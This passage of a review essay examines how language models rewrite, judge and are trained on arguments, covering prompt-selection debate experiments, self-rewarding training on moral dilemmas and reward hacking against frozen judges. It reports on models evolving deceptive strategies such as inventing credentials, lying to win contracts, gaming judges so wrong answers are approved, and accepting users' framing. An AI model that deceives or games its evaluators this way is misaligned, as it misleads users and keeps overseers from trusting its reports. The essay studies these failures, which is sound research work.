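| Relative clauses | −66% | −72% | −38% | −53% |
| Depth of rhetorical structure | −21% | −33% | −19% | +17% |
| Explanatory links between statements | −55% | −69% | −70% | −83% |
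| Premises per text | −4.9 | −8.9 | −2.5 | −0.1 |

Llama shortened everything except the very short arguments and used longer words throughout. The reading-ease score is

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Sentences in the self-driving drafts had 13% to 17% fewer words after rewriting. That should have raised the readability score, so the rewrites' longer words must explain why it fell. Huber and Niklaus conclude that the longer words convey more information without hurting readability, but their own readability scores contradict this.

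Llama rarely added or deleted sentences. It mostly merged them, about 5.5 times per first draft, and the average draft had 25 sentences. It kept the paragraphs in the same order and often gave each one a heading, which most of the judges Soumik tested would have favoured.

The apparent loss of premises may come from merging sentences, because the program that counted premises gave each sentence a single label, so two premises in one sentence counted as one. The loss of explanatory links is harder to dismiss, because it is much larger than the loss of length. However, the program that found these links labels only about 58% of them correctly, and it may depend on words such as "because". If so, Llama may have kept the reasons and removed the words that mark them as reasons. Readers would then have to work out for themselves which statement supports which.

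The models rated the rewritten texts as more persuasive, with scores rising by 33% for the student essays and 91% for the second drafts on self-driving cars. Those second drafts gained more than the first drafts, although the students had already improved them with an expert's advice, so the gains don't simply reflect how much room for improvement a draft had.

Huber and Niklaus also compared originals and rewrites themselves, without knowing which was which, and preferred the rewrite 79% of the time. They agreed with each other on 65.8% of the texts, but two people who each picked the rewrite 79% of the time at random would agree on about 67%. So they liked the rewrites in general, but the results don't show that they agreed on which texts had improved.

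### Whether the meaning survives

Huber and Niklaus report that rewriting did not change what the texts meant, but their measures of meaning cover tone, grammar and the links between statements, not whether a rewrite still makes the same claims. When they read a sample, they found that Llama had invented references in texts that cited sources. It had also kept one student's obviously weak claim that GPS trackers could confuse a self-driving car into driving down stairs, without explaining it.

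Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested newer models on the same 86 first drafts. They gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku each draft with an expert's feedback, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own revisions from 2021. They represented each text as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many different directions, whereas the models moved the essays further and in much the same direction, even when the prompt asked only for necessary corrections or better grammar.

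The distances alone don't prove that the meaning changed, because position in such a space also depends on style, and the models changed the style a great deal. Even when told to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, while students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

Individual examples are more convincing. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The reversed reason no longer supports the student's conclusion, which Haiku kept without the "perhaps". In another essay, GPT-5 mini replaced a list of four objections to self-driving cars with a remark that the technology is imperfect. These examples show that even light editing can alter an argument, but Abdulhai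 and colleagues don't report how often such changes happened.

They also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, some with access to GPT-4o mini. Essays by people who relied heavily on the model were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without access. Access was random, but participants chose how much to rely on the model, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

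### How model essays differ from human ones

When a model writes from a question alone, instead of rewriting a person's argument, it also chooses what to argue. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23,381 essays by five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 448 longer ones from the *Boston Review*.

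For each debate, Kim and colleagues counted how many main arguments had no close match among the others from the same group, human or model. In the newspaper debates, this was true of 65.3% of the human arguments and 3.4% of the models'. One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility, a position that only two of the nine human writers took.

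Part of this gap may exist because the newspaper's editors invited the writers, presumably with some thought to getting different views, while each model received only the question. To narrow this difference, Kim and colleagues gave the models a human writer's main argument, background and tone, and compared the supporting arguments. When the same model wrote on behalf of different people, 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique, compared with 41.0% among people who shared a main argument.

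Asking for variety helped more with main arguments. When the prompt told a model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, the share of unique main arguments ranged from 45% (GPT) to 82% (Gemini). Each model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. The models were most likely to miss narrow proposals and points that depended on a particular writer's experience.

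People and models also supported their arguments differently. People more often named a case, such as Hurricane Sandy, or a specific measure, such as a bicycle lane physically separated from traffic. Models more often wrote that "research indicates" something, or recommended a general principle. On questions with two clear sides, 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1% of the human essays.

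The models' essays also had a more regular structure. Kim and colleagues labelled each paragraph's role and counted which roles followed a supporting paragraph.

| After a paragraph of support | People, newspaper | Models, newspaper | People, *Boston Review* | Models, *Boston Review* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| A proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |

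Models moved from a reason to a recommendation more than twice as often as people, who were more likely to keep developing their case. A model labelled the paragraphs, and its labels matched the agreed human ones for only 51.3% of a test sample. Random errors would tend to hide a difference rather than create one, but the labeller might also recognise a recommendation more easily in another model's tidier prose, which could inflate the difference.

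### How judges score the two

Kim and colleagues then tested six evaluators, of which three were reward models trained to predict people's preferences and three were prompted model judges. They compared 550 pairs of essays, one by a person and one by a model, that made the same main argument, so any preference had to come from the support, structure or style. The table shows the share of debates in which each evaluator favoured the model's essay. It also shows how often, among human essays only, the evaluator favoured arguments that several writers had made over arguments that only one had made.

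| Evaluator | Favoured the model's essay | Favoured common arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, reward model | 100% | 74.7% |
| ArmoRM, reward model | 100% | 67.0% |
| Judge with general criteria (MT-Bench) | 89.3% | 64.3% |
| Judge with a checklist for each debate (WildBench) | 89.5% | 70.3% |
| Judge scoring the fifteen dimensions of argument quality | 96.2% | 62.0% |
| Reward model for creative writing | 50.7% | 59.3% |

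(Neither figure for the creative-writing model differs significantly from an even split.)

Scoring by the fifteen dimensions did not make the judge favour the human essays more. The creative-writing model favoured neither people nor models, so a general ability to recognise good writing doesn't seem to explain the other results. The preference was weaker but still present when evaluators saw only a statement of each main argument, and it persisted after a model paraphrased the human statements.

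These verdicts may still be right. Model essays may be clearer, and Huber and Niklaus also preferred model rewrites. An argument that several people think of independently may also be better than one that occurs to a single writer. These scores can't be compared with human preferences because Kim and colleagues didn't have readers choose between the essays. They also didn't test which feature led the evaluators to their verdicts. Removing the final proposal from a model's essay, for example, would show whether the evaluators reward it.

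If people used these evaluators to select essays, though, the selection would favour models' writing over people's and common arguments over rare ones, so readers would see fewer of the arguments that people can make on a question.

### Selection without training

Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that selection can exploit a judge's mistakes just as training can. Suppose one draft in a hundred contains a phrase the judge overrates. A batch of 100 drafts will include at least one such draft 63% of the time, and choosing the highest-scoring draft will tend to select one with that phrase.

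A revised prompt can make such an exploit permanent. Wahi describes a system for finding defects whose explanations a judge had to approve. After a new prompt gave the system the judge's preferred vocabulary, the approval rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change. A reader can inspect such a prompt, unlike a change to a model's weights, and see what the judge has selected, but can't always tell how the model will act on it.

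Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, applied this kind of selection to debate. Their algorithm, DebateQD, changes only a short prompt that tells a debater which strategy to use. It works as follows:

1. It starts with 35 prompts, five in each of seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, sympathy, emotional appeal, deception and "inept persuasion". The seed prompts are short, such as "You use logical deduction to win debates" or "You lie".
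2. The prompts compete in a tournament that pairs those with similar records. In each match, both prompts defend the right answer and the wrong one, and speak first and second in each role.
3. A program converts the results into ratings.
4. It removes the lower-rated half of each family. In the inept family it removes the better half, so that bad strategies remain for comparison.
5. A model reads the survivors and writes new prompts for the same family, a step called mutation. The next generation then competes, for 20 generations in all.

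The debates concern short stories from QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. As in Khan and colleagues' debates, only the debaters can read the stories. Each speech can have up to 150 words and each debate up to 600, which limits the effect of length bias. The same Qwen2.5 model debates, judges and writes the new prompts.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, which is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale. A strategy with rating *R*ᵢ should beat one with rating *R*ⱼ with probability

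P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

A lead of 100 points predicts a 64% win rate, and a lead of 200 predicts 76%. The program starts every strategy at 400 points and adjusts the ratings until the predicted win rates are as close as possible to the observed ones.

### Which strategies rose

Reedi and colleagues show the ratings by family for one run, with the smallest model (7 billion parameters) and 100 questions. Rationality led for most of the run and averaged above 750 by generation 16, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. The inept family stayed below 300, so the ratings at least separated bad strategies from competent ones.

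The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary and only differences between ratings predict results, so the 69% improvement that Reedi and colleagues report in rationality's rating is hard to interpret. It is more useful to compare the evolved strategies with ones that a model wrote from the seed prompts without any selection. Excluding the inept family, the evolved strategies had an average rating of 544 and the unselected ones 412. If the two sets of ratings share a scale, the evolved strategies should win about 68% of their debates against the unselected ones. Repeated selection therefore seems to have improved the strategies' ratings beyond any gain from expanding short prompts into long ones.

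The five seed prompts in the deception family included "You overemphasize things like your qualifications" and "You invent data", which had the lowest rating. By generation 5, three of the five prompts told the debater to establish its expertise, and by generation 20 all five did. One of these began by telling the debater to "position yourself as the undisputed authority on the topic", and the highest-rated one used the phrase "the leading expert in the field". Most also told the debater to stress how many people or experts agreed with it.

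The openings of these final prompts no longer mention lying or manipulation. But a language model has no career, so a debater that follows an instruction to cite its achievements has to make them up. The judge can't check them, and they have nothing to do with what happens in the story.

It is less certain that the judge rewarded the claims of authority. In generation 15, the seed prompt "You try to manipulate" was still in the family with a rating of 628, while the best elaborate prompt had 645. By the Elo formula, the elaborate prompt would win only 52% of debates between the two. The short prompt may also have led the debater to claim authority, or the model that wrote the new prompts may have kept producing the same kind of text whatever the judge preferred. The final five prompts are nearly interchangeable. The algorithm was designed to preserve variety, but it does so by keeping the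 families separate, so prompts within a family can still converge.

### Persuasion and the judge's accuracy

Despite the rise in deception, Reedi and colleagues argue in favour of selecting for persuasion. In a run with the 7-billion-parameter model and 10 questions, strategies with higher ratings led the judge to the correct answer more often on new questions (r = 0.892).

Both results can hold because a strategy's rating comes from debates against other strategies, whereas Reedi and colleagues measure the judge's accuracy when two copies of the same strategy debate each other. Suppose that claiming expertise gives a debater a 174-point Elo advantage, whether its answer is right or wrong. In either case, it would win 73% of debates against an otherwise equal opponent that doesn't claim expertise. When both debaters claim expertise, the advantage cancels out and the judge's accuracy stays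 the same. A strategy that makes debaters better at finding evidence in the story should raise both the rating and the judge's accuracy, because the story usually contains more evidence for the right answer.

The correlation also covers all seven families, including the one the algorithm was designed to keep bad. Incoherent debaters win few debates and give the judge little useful information, so including them strengthens the correlation. The correlation doesn't show that the most persuasive competent strategies are also the most informative, and deception would matter among these strategies.

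Reedi and colleagues' main claim is about overfitting, which occurs when a method does better on the questions used to select it than on new ones. They compared selection for persuasion with selection for truth, in which two strategies still defend opposite answers but are rated jointly on how often the judge picks the right one. The table shows the judge's accuracy on the training questions minus its accuracy on new ones, in percentage points. A negative figure means the judge was more accurate on the new questions.

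| Model and aim of selection | 3 training questions | 5 training questions | 10 training questions | 100 training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, persuasion | −2.27 | −2.77 | −1.08 | −0.37 |
| 7B, truth | 11.67 | 4.67 | 4.75 | 0.22 |
| 32B, persuasion | 1.52 | −1.92 | 0.04 | −0.29 |
| 32B, truth | 3.33 | 0.00 | 2.45 | −1.90 |
| 72B, persuasion | −7.11 | −2.27 | −0.71 | −0.41 |
| 72B, truth | 2.59 | −6.00 | 2.33 | 2.77 |

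(7B, 32B and 72B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.)

The gap was lower under persuasion in 10 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 13.94 points. That largest difference was for the smallest model, with only three training questions and three new ones. With 100 questions, the gap was 0.6 and 3.2 points lower under persuasion for two of the models, and 1.6 points lower under truth for the third.

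Reedi and colleagues take the smaller gaps as evidence that competition produces reasoning that carries over to new questions. A simpler explanation is that selection for persuasion never uses the correct answers, so it can't favour strategies that happen to suit the answers to three particular questions. Its gap should be close to zero however well or badly the strategies reason, as it would be on average for a judge that tossed a coin. Accuracy on new questions is a better test, and Reedi and colleagues report that selection for persuasion often matched or beat selection for truth there. This result is more impressive because selection for persuasion needs no correct answers, but it is little evidence of which method would do better when many are available.

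The two conditions differ in how a model writes new strategies as well as in what they reward. In the persuasion condition, the model is told to make the strategies as persuasive as possible, while in the truth condition it writes them in pairs and is told to make them more truth-seeking. Some of the difference in results may come from these instructions rather than from selection.

### The limits of one task

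These results all come from one family of older models and one reading-comprehension test. Each question has a right answer in a text that both debaters have read, so a debater can contradict a false claim about the story. Arguments about policy or morality have no such text. The judge was also untrained and came from the same model family as the debaters, so a different judge might have selected different strategies. Reedi and colleagues warn against selecting for persuasion alone because it can reward deception.

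*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested selection in a setting where false claims are harder to expose. In 50 invented business scenarios, two models competed for a contract. Each had a private profile of its abilities, costs and deadlines, and GPT-4o, acting as the client, saw only what the bidders said. After a session, a bidder revised its written strategy based on the result. When the rules allowed deception, one revision raised a Qwen model's win rate from 12% to 56%, and the model also made more false claims. Deceptive strategies carried over to new scenarios better than honest ones.

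Before any revision, models that were allowed to deceive made more false claims but were not clearly more successful. Ying and colleagues tested only one round of revision, which is too few to support their description of deception as a stable outcome of evolution. However, a bidder can't see its rival's private profile, so it can question a false claim about the rival's abilities but has no evidence to disprove it. A debater who has read the same story as its opponent does have that evidence, which may be why rationality stayed ahead of deception for so long in DebateQD.

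## Training a model on its own judgments of argument quality

Self-rewarding training changes a model's weights, using the model's judgments of its own answers as the reward, whereas rewriting an argument or selecting a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. When the answers are arguments, this training can teach the model to write to whatever standard it applies when judging them.

### The original method

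Developers usually trained a separate reward model on human preferences and then froze it, so it couldn't improve along with the model it was used to train. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this limit by having a single model, Llama 2 70B, both write the answers and judge them.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" first trained a model on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt. It scored each answer three times on a five-point scale, and the three scores were averaged. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, which was used to train the model with direct preference optimization (DPO). The newly trained model then wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

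After one round, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers in 55.5% of comparisons and the old model's in 11.7%. After a second round, the newest model won 47.7% of comparisons with its predecessor and lost 12.5%. The model also seemed to become a better judge, since its ranking of two answers matched the human ranking 78.7% of the time before the first round and 81.7% after the second. But a much larger gain, from 65.1% to 78.7%, had come from training on the initial grading examples, which Yuan and colleagues had checked against human rankings.

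The answers also became 2.3 times as long. Many judges favour longer answers, so length may explain some of the wins, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. They left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own errors as a judge.

### One dilemma, eight answers

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the method to moral argument in October 2026. They expected that if a model learned to argue better, it would also make better moral judgments. They trained Gemma-4 4B, whose verdicts on clear pairs of human arguments usually matched people's.

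A larger model found dilemmas in four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A typical one is whether a man may steal bread for a starving child. The larger model also wrote each dilemma as logical statements, and a program checked that the person facing it could fulfil either duty but not both. This ruled out easy compromises, and 156 of 185 dilemmas passed. The bread dilemma is also the worked example in the larger model's instructions, but that version would fail the check because it lists the theft among the facts of the case, which leaves no way to obey the duty not to steal.

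Each dilemma was used in five prompts, one for each ethical framework: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. The model was told to resolve the dilemma strictly within the assigned framework and recommend a course of action.

Suppose the prompt is the bread dilemma under utilitarianism. The model writes its eight answers, reasoning privately before each one, and then makes the 56 pairwise judgments. If it prefers a different answer when the order changes, the pair counts as a tie.

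The Rao–Kupper formula, a variant of Bradley–Terry that allows for ties, turns the results into a strength *s* for each answer. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues don't report the value of its tie parameter ν. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong answers would tie 20% of the time, as in the earlier example. With the same ν, if e^s were three times as large for one answer as for the other, the stronger answer would win 67% of the time, lose 18% and tie 15%. Because ties are more common between closely matched answers, a tie is evidence that two strengths are similar.

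The training program then subtracts a penalty for length. An answer's reward is

*r*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ − 0.30 × (length of *i* − average length) / (standard deviation of length),

where the average and standard deviation come from the same eight answers. An answer with a strength of 0.8 that is one standard deviation longer than average gets a reward of 0.5.

Finally, the program compares each answer with the rest of its group. The leave-one-out advantage is

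*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (average reward of the other seven answers).

If the other seven average −0.07, the answer with a reward of 0.5 has an advantage of 0.57. Training makes an answer's wording more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not divide the advantage by the spread of rewards within the group, a common step that gives more influence to groups whose rewards are nearly equal.

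The update applies only to the visible answer. This masking is meant to keep the reward from directly shaping the private reasoning, which researchers may want to read to see how the model reached its answer. Another penalty discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour.

Each update used 32 prompts and 1,792 judgments. Training went through the prompts twice, for 48 updates and about 86,000 judgments. The writer and the judge shared the same weights, so every update also changed the judge.

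### What the reward selected

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared first-pass and second-pass answers to the same prompts to see how the writing changed. Of 101 linguistic features, 58 changed in the same direction in all three training runs. The table shows the percentage change in some of them for the main run.

| Feature | Kantian | Utilitarian | Virtue | Care | Social contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
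| "Must", "should" | +24 | +34 | +36 | +49 | +39 |
| "Not" | +30 | +55 | +19 | +27 | +31 |
| "Can", "may", "might" | −13 | +26 | +22 | +27 | +12 |
| "Even if", "no matter" | −42 | −30 | −30 | −50 | −33 |
| "Though", "although" | −11 | −39 | −14 | −24 | −36 |
| "Because" | −29 | −22 | −24 | −26 | −2 |
| Sentence length | −6 | −5 | −6 | −6 | −8 |

The sentences also had fewer nested clauses, and bullet points and bold type replaced headings. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call the result a prescriptive register. In an early answer about whether the state may execute a prisoner, the model explained that human dignity has unconditional worth "because" people are rational agents, while in a later answer it began its resolution with what "we must" do.

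Training changed the style of the answers rather than their ethical doctrine. Most features moved in the same direction under every ethical framework, and answers to Kantian prompts used fewer Kantian terms (18.9 per 1,000 words, down from 21.9).

The later answers used "because" less often, but they may not have given fewer reasons. Words such as "thus" became more common, so the model may have given the same reasons first and then drawn the obligation from them. Word counts can't settle this. Fewer uses of "although" and "even if" suggest, but don't prove, that the later answers conceded less to the other side.

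The answers also got longer, which accounts for much of the rise in "must" and "should". The rise was 1.01 standard deviations in total, but 0.26 after adjustment for length.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then checked whether the judge's preferences could explain the new style. For each feature, they measured how much more reward an answer received than the others in its group when it had more of that feature, and compared this with how much the feature increased between the two passes. The two measures need not agree, because the first compares answers written at the same time and the second tracks change over time. But if the rewards drove the change, features associated with higher reward should have become more common.

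They generally did, with a correlation of 0.61. "Must" and "should" earned more reward than any other feature of the register. About half of the 58 features were significantly associated with reward, and 82% of those moved in the rewarded direction.

This comparison shows part of the judge's unstated standard. The judge's instructions list the fifteen dimensions of argument quality and don't mention words of obligation. The judge also has instructions to disregard writing style unless a dimension requires considering it.

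The judge may, though, be responding to the clear recommendation the prompt asked for, rather than to the word "must" itself. That would be a reasonable standard, and an answer that gives a clear recommendation will probably contain "must" or "should". Replacing "must" with softer wording in finished answers and judging them again would separate the two explanations. The reward also doesn't explain every change, since bullet points became more common even though answers with more of them received slightly less reward.

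### Longer answers despite the penalty

The average answer grew from 780 words to 1,078, even though the penalty made longer answers earn slightly less than shorter ones in the same group.

The penalty couldn't stop this because it compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the eight answers average 780 words, with a standard deviation of 100. An 880-word answer then loses 0.30. If the average later rises to 1,078 and the standard deviation stays the same, an answer of that length gains 0.59 for being shorter than average. If all eight answers grow by the same amount, their penalties stay the same.

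This explains why nothing limited the length of the answers, but not why they grew. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the new register contributed, because the rewarded words tend to appear in longer answers. Masking may also have contributed, because the visible answer was the only text the reward could shape directly. The private reasoning shrank from 392 words to 265 while the answers grew. When the researchers trained the model again without masking, the reasoning grew by 47% and the answers by only 17%. A penalty measured from a fixed length would also discourage growth shared by all eight answers.

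### Consistency without better judgment

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the trained model on three collections that it hadn't seen in training. MoralChoice contains short dilemmas with two options, and they checked whether the model's verdict changed when they swapped the order of the options. ELEPHANT contains posts by people seeking advice about everyday conflicts. In MORABLES, the task is to give the moral of a fable.

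The table also shows results for the original model with four worked examples in its prompt, chosen either at random or to demonstrate the desired behaviour. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Original model | After training | Four random examples | Four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed by order, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Verdict reversed by order, clear dilemmas | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
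| Advice is indirect | 25.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Sides with the narrator | 45.3 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 26.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 81.4 | 29.0 |
| Chooses the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | – | – |

Training more than halved the reversals on ambiguous dilemmas and made the advice much more direct. The model also described dilemmas as ambiguous slightly more often (19.1%, up from 16.0%), so it didn't become more consistent by overlooking the conflicts.

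The trained model's judgment didn't improve in the same way. The narrator test presents the same conflict from each side, and a model fails if it agrees with whoever is telling the story. The trained model failed about as often as the original, did slightly worse on the fables, and accepted the user's framing more often.

Each model scored its own answers for framing, so training may have changed the scoring as well as the advice. When the larger Gemma-4 31B scored the same answers, its figure also rose, from 54.3% to 58.6%. The two judges' estimates of how common the problem is differ enormously, so only the direction of the change is informative. Accepting a user's framing isn't always a mistake, though ELEPHANT counts it as one.

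De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that a model's judgments can be consistent without being valid. A model that always recommends the more cautious option will give the same verdict whichever option comes first, even when caution is wrong. Swapping the options can therefore reveal that a judgment is unreliable, but a verdict that stays the same may still be wrong.

They suggest that decisiveness made the model easier to lead. A model that learns to reach a verdict needs premises, and the easiest ones to use are those in the prompt. They haven't tested whether the model becomes more decisive and easier to lead at the same time during training. The training prompts are another possible explanation. Each one stated the facts of the case and assigned a framework, so a good answer worked within them, and the model had little reason to learn to question a premise.

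Consistency is easy to produce with worked examples. Four random examples reduced reversals on ambiguous dilemmas more than training did, without changing any weights. But with those examples, the model accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of posts by its own scoring and called 103 of 587 clear dilemmas irresolvable. The chosen examples did better and were the only method that substantially reduced siding with the narrator, but with them the model still called 32 of the clear dilemmas irresolvable, compared with 5 for the original model and 3 for the trained one. The chosen examples also differed between ELEPHANT and MoralChoice, so no single prompt achieved all the results in that column.

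### Changing the dilemmas and the masking

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues repeated the training twice, changing one part of the method each time. In one run, they replaced the dilemmas from novels with ones a model had made up. In the other, they removed the masking, so the reward also shaped the private reasoning.

The invented dilemmas produced much the same style. Of the features that had changed significantly in the main run, 69% changed again, typically by nearly as much. The style therefore didn't come from nineteenth-century prose. Without masking, a similar share of the features changed, but by less.

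Both runs kept the improvement in consistency, but neither improved moral judgment over the original model. The model trained without masking recovered about two of the three points lost on fables, but it accepted the user's framing more often than the model from the main run, whether it or the larger model did the scoring.

Both runs also sided with the narrator more often than the main run, by 3.7 and 4.6 points. Since two unrelated changes had nearly the same effect, the main run may have been less sycophantic by chance. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version only once, and their confidence intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. The consistency result is more secure because it appeared in all three runs.

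### The judge changes too

Training made the model less stable as a judge. On the crowd-rated arguments, swapping the order of the two arguments changed which one it preferred in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. It also declared more ties, so the share of pairs without a clear winner rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. Its accuracy hardly changed on the pairs it could resolve both before and after training (82.4% and 82.2%).

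The same model therefore became more consistent in its moral verdicts but less consistent in comparing arguments. If its judgments of its own answers also became less stable, later updates relied on a weaker training signal than earlier ones. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured the change only on arguments written by people.

They also never trained the model against a fixed judge, so we can't tell from their results whether it picked up this register from judging its own work or would have with any judge of argument quality. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues made that comparison for a different task in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026), where they trained Llama-3.1-8B to give safe answers. They added random errors to the model's verdicts until only 72.1% matched those of GPT-5. The first round of training was the same in both conditions. After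 that round, the quality of the answers fell another 12.8 points when the judge changed with the model and 0.1 points when it stayed fixed.

Self-judging can therefore turn moderate errors into large ones. In the same experiment, it improved the answers when at least 84.8% of the initial verdicts were right, had almost no effect at 80.6%, and clearly made them worse at 72.1%. These thresholds vary with the model and the task, so they don't show how reliable a judge of moral arguments has to be. Using a fixed judge wouldn't remove a systematic preference either, so a judge that favoured "must" would keep rewarding it throughout training.

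The largest gap in the evidence is that no people read the trained model's answers and compared them with the original model's. The training was supposed to produce better arguments. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues show that it produced different ones, but it is unknown whether people would find them better. All the results also come from one small model, and larger models may respond differently.

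### Rewarding agreement instead of argument quality

Another form of self-training has produced large gains in accuracy. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a small model solve a problem, read each other's solutions and answer again. Training then favours solutions that reached the majority's final answer over those that didn't, and no judge assesses how good the arguments are.

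Llama-8B's accuracy on competition mathematics problems rose from 22.9% to 46.0% for a single answer, and from 32.8% to 59.7% for the majority answer after a debate. Training on the correct answers instead of the majority's worked about equally well (61.8% against 60.8% in a direct comparison).

Part of the improvement came from learning to finish answers within the limit of about 200 words, since the untrained models often ran out of space. With that limit, training raised Qwen-2B's accuracy on competition problems from 11.6% to 26.8%. Without the limit and at full numerical precision, accuracy rose only from 48.2% to 54.4%. But on easier school problems, accuracy without the limit still rose from 50.8% to 75.5%.

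In these experiments, consistency and accuracy rose together, with correlations above 0.86. This is compatible with the results on moral dilemmas, because agreement on a mathematical answer is evidence that the answer is right. If each of three copies is right half the time, and each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten numbers, at least two copies will agree on the right answer 50% of the time and on the same wrong answer about 7% of the time. A majority answer will therefore be right about 87% of the time. Real errors are less scattered, but Samanta and colleagues found that majority answers were right 68.0% of the time and minority answers 28.1%.

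How often an answer uses "must" and "should" has no comparable link to whether it is right. Agreement between answers wouldn't help much with moral dilemmas either. Eight answers may recommend the same action because they come from the same model and reflect its habits, and nobody has an answer key to check how often the majority is right.

Even in mathematics and science, a model's agreement with itself can stop being a sign of accuracy if training continues. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that a model's reward for agreeing with itself suddenly jumped while its accuracy on new problems collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples of this kind of failure. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, a small Qwen model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question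 about a spinning wheel. The model earned the full reward because every attempt gave the same answer.

A wrong majority answer is also hard to correct using only the model's own answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouraging a model to try more varied answers can keep the right one from disappearing, but can't make it the most common if the method treats all answers alike. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes safeguards that intervene when the right answer starts to vanish, but adds that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is unsettled when training without correct answers works.

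In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that judged its own solutions eventually learned to get wrong ones approved, and its accuracy fell sharply while its reward kept rising. Including the correct answers for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. For programming tasks, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a separate check to decide whether each attempt succeeded, and the model then ranks each attempt only against others with the same result. The model's preferences can affect how it solves a problem, but they can't make a failed attempt score higher than a successful one.

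Moral dilemmas have no correct answers to mix into the training. The program that checked the dilemmas from the novels could show that feeding the child and obeying the law were incompatible, but the ranking of the two duties came only from the model's own verdicts.

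## Training debaters against a separate judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei intended debate as a training method in which a model learns to make the arguments that win. In most recent experiments, the judge is a separate model with fixed weights. Such a judge can't deteriorate along with the debaters, as the self-judging Gemma model did. But it keeps making the same mistakes, and the model in training has many thousands of attempts to find them.

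### The course of a run

Suppose a model is trained to solve math problems, and the judge accepts or rejects each solution without seeing the correct answer. The reward curve shows the share of solutions the judge accepts during training. The accuracy curve shows the share that are correct, which the experimenters measure with an answer key they don't use in training.

If the accuracy is *q*, and the judge accepts right solutions with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*, then

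reward = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, subtracts the accuracy to get the gap between the two curves:

reward − accuracy = (1 − *q*)*b* − *q*(1 − *a*).

The gap is the share of solutions that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are right but rejected. An invented run might go like this:

| Stage | Right solutions accepted (*a*) | Wrong solutions accepted (*b*) | Accuracy | Reward |
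|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Peak accuracy | 95% | 60% | 72% | 85% |
| Late | 98% | 90% | 65% | 95% |

Reward and accuracy both rise at first, because the judge is 50 percentage points more likely to accept a right solution than a wrong one. This difference, *a* − *b*, is the judge's discrimination. It shrinks to 35 points and then to 8 as the model learns what makes a wrong solution convincing. Being right then earns little extra reward, so accuracy stalls and falls while the reward keeps climbing. The reward curve alone looks like steady progress, so without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop training.

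The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues with showing in 2023 that this gap grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed the growth, but each round helped less than the one before.

### Runs with no early gain

Training against some judges produces no useful learning. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems against eight frozen judges. The table shows the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) before training and after 150 steps with five of the judges. Its accuracy before training was 33%.

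| Judge | Solutions accepted, before | Solutions accepted, after | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% | 100% | 2% |
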